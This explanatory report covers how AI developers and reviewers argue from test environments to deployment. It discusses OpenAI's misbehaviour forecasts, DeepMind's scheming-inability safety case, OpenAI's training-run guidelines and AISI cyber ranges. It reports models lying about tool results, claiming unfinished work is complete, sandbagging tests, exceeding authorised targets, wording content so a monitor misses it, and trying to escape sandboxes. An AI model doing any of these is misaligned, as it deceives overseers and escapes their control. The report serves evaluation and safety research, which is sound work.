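Both limits are correct, but the one that is fifty times lower describes the stand-in. The shop can apply it to real customers only by assuming that severe failures are no more common in deployment than with the stand-in, and the 400 pairs cannot confirm this. Even if one real session in 200 ended in a severe failure, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none in the 400 pairs. To get the lower limit without that assumption, the shop would need 20,000 real sessions without a severe failure.

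The bound also shows why a 0% result means little without the number of runs. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 0%. That is clearly an improvement, but the true rate in the test could still be as high as 3% if there were 100 runs, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

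### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Testers may need many sessions to see a rare failure, but they can make it more common in a known way and then correct the estimated rate for that change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first show that checking one response per request can miss harmful ones. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

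Their method is *importance sampling*:

1. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often.
2. They sample answers from the unsafe version and have a judge model mark the harmful ones.
3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

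Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 50 times, each time with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's actual rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would probably not have seen the answer. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

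The results also show that the risk depends heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but 19% for one paraphrase of the same question.

Angell and colleagues extend their estimates to new requests by calculating the chance that at least one of n requests has a risk above some level. This chance is 1 − s^n, where s is the share of requests at or below that level. If one test request in 2,000 has a risk above 10%, a set of 10,000 new requests has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such request. The method worked well on paraphrases that they had set aside. But they had randomly split 25 paraphrases of each request between the measured and set-aside groups, so most of the set-aside requests closely resembled some they had already measured.

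The shop could use this method only if it had access to its model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from small models without extended reasoning. They describe an extension to conversations, which multiplies the statistical weights given to successive turns. Over 20 tool calls, a few sessions could have almost all the statistical weight, which would make the estimate unstable. The method can also miss a failure that the unsafe version rarely produces. If the customers and tools are simulated, even a precise estimate gives only the failure rate in the simulation.

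Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no weights in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate random prompts, keep the fraction that produced the worst behaviour, create variations on those, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a behaviour reached after three rounds has a probability of roughly 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their prompts are strings of word fragments picked by a mathematical formula, so they warn against treating the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The shop could use these probabilities to compare two models, but not to support a ceiling.

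Williams and colleagues suggest a method for future versions of deployment simulation that is closer to what the shop needs. Testers would oversample the real conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correct for the oversampling. Like the current version, this would still miss failures that depend on the agent being able to take new kinds of action.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

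Few developers have compared their predictions with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues did so for three OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each release, they ran a deployment simulation on conversations with the preceding model. A set of graders, each a language model with its own instructions, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's replies, and the researchers used the resulting rates as their forecast. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. A grader's mistakes therefore affect both the forecast and the rate measured after release, and both may differ from the true rate of misbehaviour.

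Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful or disallowed replies, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. One of the nine is *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. This second method is available for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

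Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, forecasts can rank them well enough to produce a high correlation and still be wrong by a factor of three.

The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Across the nine categories, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were in extremism, where they found no violations by any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the difference is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

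Predicting the size of a rate was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
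| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. It also predicted that two other misbehaviours would become much rarer, but both became more common. For calculator hacking, the old rate was too low by a factor of 3, and the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

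Overall, the forecasts from deployment simulation did no better than assuming no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether its average was better gave p = 0.66. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less.

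The large changes matter most for a launch decision, so the method is useful despite the overall result. But a company does not know in advance which rates will change, so it should publish the old rate beside each forecast and investigate any large difference between them.

### Separating environment error from sample error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation behaves unlike the real service, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. After release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment:

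- Comparing this extra simulation with GPT-5.4's real rate isolates the *environment error*, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ.
- Comparing it with the original forecast isolates the *conversation-sample error*, because the model and the simulated surroundings are the same and only the conversations differ.

The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the simulation halves the estimated rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, which is closer than it would be with only one of the errors.

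The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

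The conversations can change too. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. The researchers concluded that more recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

After launch, the shop can make the same split by running version 1 in the stand-in on cases taken from live sessions and comparing the failure rate with both the live rate and the original 2.0%. If the stand-in still gives 2.0%, the shop should repair its simulated tools and customers. If it gives 3.5%, matching the live rate, the stand-in was accurate and the original test cases were too easy.

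### The detection threshold and the amended preregistration

The graders could count only misbehaviour that someone had already described. Williams and colleagues therefore also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They derived this threshold as follows:

1. They had about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that their automated audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times.
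2. They assumed that there were at most ten new behaviours, and allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each.
3. A behaviour with 20 expected occurrences has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty in 700,000 is 0.00286%.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The threshold is about seven times the zero-failure bound for the same number of conversations, because the researchers assumed that the audit would detect ten occurrences of a misbehaviour, but not necessarily one. They had little evidence for this assumption. Their only example was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was detected when they applied the audit retrospectively.

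The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests publicly so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They filed the original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines. One was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

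| Version | Better than the old rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the method look worse, which is evidence of the researchers' honesty, and the researchers state that the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation. Only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI decided to release the model. The shop is in the same position before launch, so the March row is the fairest guide to what it could have learned from such forecasts.

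### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared 19 misbehaviour rates in the replies with the rates in real use.

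The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, which used three of these models, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.8 with recent private conversations. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

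The method was least accurate for agents. Its errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to tools and longer tasks as in the others. An outside auditor of the shop's agent would therefore need recent records of customer-service sessions with tool calls, because a public collection of chats would not be an adequate substitute.

### Freezing the measures before launch

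A forecast is useful as a check only if the later measurement counts the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts published with the model, such as 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 replies. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the figures were no longer comparable.

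Before launch, the shop should write down and date:

- the forecast, 3.5% with an interval from 1.9% to 5.1% for covered types, and up to 7.0% overall
- the scoring instructions, including the version of any model that applies them
- the policy, and what counts as a breach or a severe failure
- how it will select live sessions, how many it will review, and when
- the results that will make it withdraw the claim

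If the shop later improves its scoring, it should score the same live sessions with both the old and new versions. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in the results comes from the agent or from the new scoring.

### Widening access in stages

Since the pilot did not establish the claim, the shop should expand the agent's access to customers in stages, to limit the damage while evidence accumulates. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra inside the company. The model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and its deployment was restricted at first, before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. Monitoring software alerted people who could stop the model's work.

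After the pilot, the shop could send a random tenth of sessions to the agent, with staff approving only refunds above £50. It would then review 3,000 of those sessions, chosen at random, and count attempted breaches that staff prevented. The sessions would include untested types in their natural proportion, so the shop would no longer have to add an allowance for them to its estimate of the failure rate. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 150 hours.

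With a ceiling of 5%, the shop can expect at most 150 breaches. Chance makes the count vary, so it needs two thresholds:

| Breaches in 3,000 live sessions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 126 or fewer | The rate is below 5%, and the shop can open the agent to more customers |
| 127 to 174 | The claim remains unproven, and access stays as it is |
| 175 or more | The rate is above 5%, and the shop withdraws the claim |

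If the claim were exactly on the borderline, each outer result would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is 3.5%, the shop has about a 98% chance of ending in the top row. These thresholds apply to a single count at the end, not to weekly checks that stop at the first favourable result.

### Results that withdraw the claim

The breach count is only one reason to withdraw the claim. If the shop changes the language model, tools or refund policy, the claim also lapses until the shop has tested the new version. The claim doesn't cover sessions in which a run-time monitor detects that an assumption is false. After a severe failure, the shop should suspend the tool involved, even if the breach rate is low.

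The 3,000 reviews will probably miss very rare failures. Even if they find no severe failures, the rate could still be 0.1%. The shop should also use sources that cover every session, such as customers' complaints and a daily comparison of refunds with payment records. A single confirmed case from these sources is enough to act on, although they don't give an unbiased failure rate, because a customer who receives too much money may not complain.

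If the shop withdraws the claim, it can return refunds to staff and still let the agent answer questions about orders. It should plan for this before launch and give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the agent's success, because after launch there will be pressure to explain away each bad result.

If the live failure rate for covered types turns out to be 1%, the safety claim holds, but the rate is below the forecast interval of 1.9% to 5.1%. The shop should find out why before it uses the same stand-in to approve version 2, because the next forecast may be too low.

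## How published safety cases argue from tests to deployment

The shop now has 20,000 simulated sessions, 400 paired sessions, a list of assumptions and a plan for withdrawing its claim. A safety case combines these into one structured argument, so that whoever approves the launch can see how they fit together. AI developers have begun to write safety cases about failures far more serious than a mistaken refund, and outsiders have begun to criticise those cases.

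### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. They define an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim being supported.

The shop's logs support a claim about the failure rate in the stand-in, but the shop wants to establish a claim about the failure rate with real customers. The step from the first claim to the second depends on the premises about fidelity, coverage, behaviour in tests and later changes. A diagram that connected the logs directly to the second claim would look complete but would omit this step, which is the most likely to fail.

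A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step of a safety case. Some defeaters suggest that the safety claim is false, as a 7% failure rate in deployment would. Others, such as a simulated payment service that never times out, only weaken the evidence's support for the claim.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind didn't try to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has acceptable aims. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its aims were bad, because it lacks the necessary abilities. This is an *inability argument*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its structure:

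1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled people. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts and seeking out new ones.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm.

DeepMind supports the stealth requirement by comparing the model to an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites earlier work on how a deceptive model might behave.

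The second step relies on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for an ability that testers can't safely observe in real use. DeepMind reports that the model passes two of the five stealth tasks and three of the eleven situational-awareness tasks. In one stealth task, the model has to find an opportunity for sabotage, remove the traces and avoid later detection. In another, it has to word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. Most of the situational-awareness tasks place the model on a Linux computer, where it can finish its work only if it notices a restriction and edits a configuration file.

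The argument has some redundancy because the model needs both stealth and awareness. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. If the reader also thinks there is a 5% chance that the model failed the tests on purpose, the total rises to about 6%, because a model capable of that would probably have both abilities. Two sets of tests that share a weakness are therefore much less reassuring than two independent sets.

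DeepMind's argument from these tests to deployment relies on the premise that a model that fails the tasks would also be unable to scheme successfully inside the company. The tests therefore need to give the model at least as much help as deployment does, because a model that fails with little information and few tools may succeed with more. This differs from the shop's requirement that tests be at least as difficult as real sessions, which it needs because easy tests hide breaches.

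The shop would face the same problem if it claimed that its agent cannot find a stranger's address from a name alone. The agent might fail in every test because the simulated search tool accepts only order numbers. If the real order records include delivery notes such as "leave with Mrs Patel at number 12", the agent could find some addresses without becoming any more capable.

### The doubts that DeepMind listed itself

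DeepMind published many of the objections to its own case, which Barrett and colleagues mark in their list of defeaters. Several concern the tests:

- The tasks may be too hard or too specific. It is unclear whether the stealth results carry over to sabotage of computer code or research, two of the main threats that DeepMind has in mind.
- Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Better surrounding software could improve its results, and it may have recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*.
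- Few people attempted the tasks for comparison, so the human scores are noisy. DeepMind also describes its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

The other doubts concern the comparison with employees. A model can act faster than a person and may have more opportunities to do harm. It might write code too advanced for its reviewers to understand, and would then need little stealth. Its overseers may also be less thorough than those of human staff, because they have too much AI-written code to read or close supervision costs money.

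DeepMind nevertheless expects the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues infer that DeepMind considers the remaining risks acceptable, and object that it neither estimates them nor explains why. Publishing the doubts made the case much easier to review, but a reader still can't tell whether DeepMind thinks the chance of sandbagging is one in ten or one in a million.

### How the external review worked

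Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework Bloomfield helped develop, which is meant to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for confirmation.

Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that their doubts would not influence one another's. They then checked its logic, modelled the system it describes and worked out ways the AI model could cause severe harm. Finally, they wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that harm will occur.

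The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms, such as that it lacked a formal hazard log, would be unfair to an exploratory paper. Their criticisms of the step from tests to deployment apply either way, because they concern whether the conclusion follows from the test results.

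DeepMind does not specify whether "AI model" means only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. The reviewers drew their own diagram with eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the gateway to tools, the monitors and the people who approve work. They label the language model as the only component that DeepMind's evaluations test. This is slightly overstated, since they also describe the model running as an agent with access to files. But that setup is part of the test, not of any described deployment.

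The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind does not say which teams will use the model, what tasks they will use it for, or who will check its work. Without this information, nobody can list the differences between the tests and deployment or judge whether they matter.

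DeepMind limits its safety case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers call this boundary informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. They add that developers are trying to improve planning and situational awareness, since both make a model more useful. A new training method could therefore invalidate the case within weeks, even though the case would still count as current under the four-month limit.

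### Weighing what a failed task shows

Two of the reviewers judged each test result by how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the stealth results give "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks robust top-level stealth on these tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions for situational awareness.

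Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks depend on editing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model may fail a configuration task because it does not understand its situation, but also because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Poor performance is therefore weaker evidence of low situational awareness than it seems, and repeating similar tasks may not help much.

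Suppose a model that has basic situational awareness would still fail each of these nine tasks 30% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would fail all nine about once in 50,000 attempts, so nine failures would be strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. If the failures instead came from a single weakness, such as never editing configuration files, it would fail all nine 30% of the time, and nine failures would be no stronger evidence than one.

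The reviewers did not publish numerical scores because they considered the probabilities required too subjective. They also thought the real dispute was whether the tasks measure the right ability and whether the results transfer to deployment. The two reviewers who worked on the scores found that doing so made them examine the evidence carefully, but that the scores were not directly useful.

### The case against relying on the evaluations

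The first counter-case concludes that the evaluations cannot support DeepMind's claim. Barrett and colleagues give six reasons and hold that any one of them, if strong enough, would be sufficient:

1. The model may have sandbagged, so its scores are only a lower limit on its ability.
2. The situational-awareness tasks are too narrow and cover only single sessions, so they miss what a model could learn from memory or repeated use.
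3. Only two of the five stealth tasks give meaningful support to the claim, and two others are weak evidence against it.
4. Testing a system whose inner workings are unknown cannot give the assurance needed where a failure could cause severe harm.
5. The tests record what the model did, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and chose not to act on it.
6. DeepMind does not argue that behavioural tests are sufficient on their own, without other kinds of evidence.

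The first and fifth reasons are closely related, and both are serious because DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, and a model needs some situational awareness to sandbag strategically. A model with the ability that the tests are supposed to rule out may therefore also be able to fail them deliberately.

For the fourth reason, the reviewers point out that engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the zero-failure rule that gave the shop its upper limits, that would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The comparison seems only partly fair, because DeepMind claims that the model lacks an ability, not that it rarely uses one. A few questions can establish that somebody doesn't speak Hungarian, as long as they are trying to answer.

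The comparison is fairer if a model succeeds only some of the time. A model that completes a cover-up once in 1,000 attempts would probably look incapable in a few dozen trials, yet would succeed about 1,000 times if a company gave it a million opportunities. The reviewers had already questioned, in their first notes, the assumption that a model either can or can't scheme. DeepMind could answer part of this objection by estimating success rates over many more attempts and stating how many opportunities the deployment would offer.

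### Which criticisms a better test environment could answer

The criticisms fall into different groups, and only some of them are about the stand-in:

| Criticism | What it concerns | Would better tests answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most awareness tasks involve a configuration file | Test environment | Yes, with more varied tasks over several sessions |
| The tests omit the deployed agent's memory, tools and permissions | Test environment | Yes, once DeepMind specifies the deployment |
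| The model may have failed on purpose | Behaviour in tests | Only in part |
| Deployment may supply information or access that the model could not obtain by itself | Test environment and threat model | In part, by testing with that information and access |
| Severe harm may not require top human-level stealth | Threat model | No |
| People may oversee AI less well than they oversee employees | Threat model | No, unless the tests include the real reviewers |
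| The case omits the company's safety management | Type of evidence | No |

The fourth row matters most for the step from tests to deployment. The reviewers describe a model that learns about its surroundings from prompts and stored memory, then combines file reads, tool calls and configuration changes that each look harmless. Such a model would need less awareness and stealth than DeepMind assumes, because the surrounding software provides some of both. DeepMind could test this by giving the model the same memory and permissions that employees would give it.

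A realistic test environment cannot make up for a wrong threat model. If a model can cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, showing that it lacks exceptional stealth is weak evidence that it is safe, even if the tests run in a perfect copy of Google. Barrett and colleagues support this objection with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

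These accidents count against the premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, because they show that ordinary oversight can let through a disastrous change that nobody tried to hide. Knight Capital is weaker evidence, since its loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers adopted for severe harm. Neither accident involved scheming, so DeepMind could avoid part of the objection by limiting its main claim to harm caused by scheming, as the reviewers recommend. The narrower claim would still be vulnerable, because a schemer that needs only one bad change to pass review may not have to stay hidden afterwards.

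Before the project began, DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim, and it could later comment on a draft of the review. The reviewers understood from this that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption explains the wording but makes the conclusion depend even more on oversight, for which the reviewers found an analogy but no worked examples or operational evidence.

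### The cyber template and an objection from safety engineers

DeepMind's case belongs to a line of work that began in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model cannot contribute to serious cyberattacks. According to Lee and colleagues, the template differed from older ones mainly by making evaluations of the model's abilities central. Engineers can often show what a conventional system can't do by analysing its design, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour.

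Like DeepMind's safety case, a cyber inability case has to argue from a model's failure on tasks in a controlled environment to its inability in real use. Cyber tasks are easier to reproduce realistically than stealth against a company's staff, because a tester can build a network with real software and check whether the model breaks in. But the testers still have to argue that real targets are no easier than the test network, that attackers won't give the model better tools, and that the model couldn't help attackers in some way the tasks don't cover.

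In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that one claim in the template, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues make the same complaint about the claim in DeepMind's case that the proxy tasks reflect real scheming ability. To fix this, the developer has to write down a reason that somebody can dispute, not just add a box to a diagram.

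Feakins and colleagues also object more broadly that many safety cases for AI amount to testing a finished model and declaring it safe to deploy because the developer found no problem. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing is only one step in that process. They want a safety case to start before development and continue until the developer retires the system, recording the hazards and what the developer changed to reduce them.

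The objection is convincing as a case against relying on a single kind of evidence. A cap on daily refunds, for example, would give the shop's engineers a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on how well the stand-in imitates customers. The comparison with aircraft is less helpful for the language model itself. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence of what the finished system will do. Developers of such models will have to rely on tests more than aircraft engineers do, which makes a sound argument from tests to deployment more important.

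Safety cases can also encourage false confidence. Feakins and colleagues discuss "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the organisation has already made. They connect it with a criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Writing a safety case is compatible with concentrating on evidence if the developer starts the case early enough for the evidence to change the system.

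### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives scores for the results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

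The documentation would cover the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of what it does, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. Several of the measures address weaknesses that the reviewers found in DeepMind's case:

- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
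- Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Developers track whether the model recognises tests and adapts its behaviour.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If the company discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, it activates a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The last measure is better than a fixed four-month period because it ends the case when a discovery is made. The dissenting report resembles the external review, but its writer works for the developer and may face the same commercial pressure as the training team. OpenAI plans to give internal oversight bodies access to the cases, but that access wouldn't allow outsiders to criticise them.

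During a training run, the model operates in the sandbox itself, so a test of whether the sandbox holds doesn't need to transfer to a different environment. It does need to transfer to later, more capable versions of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet or escape from the training system. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure than an escape is that it has a weakness.

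The argument from tests to deployment has to be made again when the model leaves the sandbox. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring at first, then more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as access widens. Evidence that was sufficient for one stage may therefore not be sufficient for the next.

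OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' limited use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The episode supports releasing models in stages, but OpenAI discovered these failures only after giving the model real work.

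### Questions for a reviewer

These cases suggest what a reviewer should ask about the step from tests to deployment:

1. **What decision does the case support, and for which system?** The answer should name the version, tools, memory, permissions, users and overseers. If it doesn't, ask for them before examining any test results. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected DeepMind's case early on such grounds and saved much of their effort.
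2. **Which argument leads from the tests to deployment?** Ask the developer to write it as a separate claim, with its own support. "The agent failed few tests" and "the tests resemble deployment" need different evidence.
3. **In which direction would an unrealistic test mislead?** If the claim is about a failure rate, look for ways in which deployment is harder than the tests. If it is about inability, look for tools, information and extra attempts that deployment would add.
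4. **How many of the tests are independent?** Group those that a single weakness could explain. Eleven tasks may amount to three.
5. **What else could explain a good result?** The agent may have recognised the test, lacked a necessary tool or misunderstood the instructions. Ask what the developer did to rule out each explanation.
6. **Could the harm happen in another way?** Look for past accidents that didn't require the ability or behaviour tested. If there are some, a more realistic stand-in won't rescue the case.
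7. **How large are the remaining doubts, and who accepted them?** A list without estimates is not enough.
8. **What would end the case's validity?** Look for events that somebody monitors, such as a new tool, a jump in ability or a failure outside the predicted range, and for a person with the power to stop the system when one occurs.
9. **Who tried to refute the case, and what did they have access to?** Reviewers who can run the tests themselves and read the logs can check much more than those who receive only a finished document.

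## What laboratories and government institutes report about their test environments

Many evaluation results are published without a safety case, so readers have to rely on the testers' own description of the test environment to judge how far the results apply outside it.

### Simulated networks without defenders

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, fills its ranges with machines, services and security weaknesses. These are arranged so that each step of an attack leads to the next. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside.

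AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how Anthropic's model performed on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

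AISI concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to. But the range has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI writes that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

By contrast, the test's token limit probably reduced the number of successes. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), when results were still improving.

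AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that the model is bad at such attacks. The result was also soon out of date. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

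### Missing obstacles and missing hazards

AISI counts completed attacks, but its ranges leave out defenders, who would make those attacks less likely to succeed. The model therefore looks more dangerous than it is. Omitting time-outs from the shop's first stand-in had the opposite effect. Time-outs make policy breaches more likely, so without them the shop's agent looks safer than it is.

Leaving the defender out of a test can greatly raise the model's success rate. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and would shut the model out after noticing one. A success rate of 30% would fall to 0.3 × 0.95³², or 5.8%. With a 10% chance per step, it would fall to 1.0%. In practice the drop might be smaller, because a model that knew about the alarms might try to avoid them. A 5.8% success rate is also still dangerous, since an attacker who tried 50 such networks could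 expect about three successes.

An undefended range is more informative when the model fails than when it succeeds. A model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one with the same tools and budget, so an undefended range suits an inability argument like DeepMind's. A success shows only that the model can take over networks as weak as the range.

The two errors also have different consequences. A developer who overestimates the danger may withhold a model it could have released, but it can still release it later. If the shop underestimates its failure rate, customers suffer before anyone notices.

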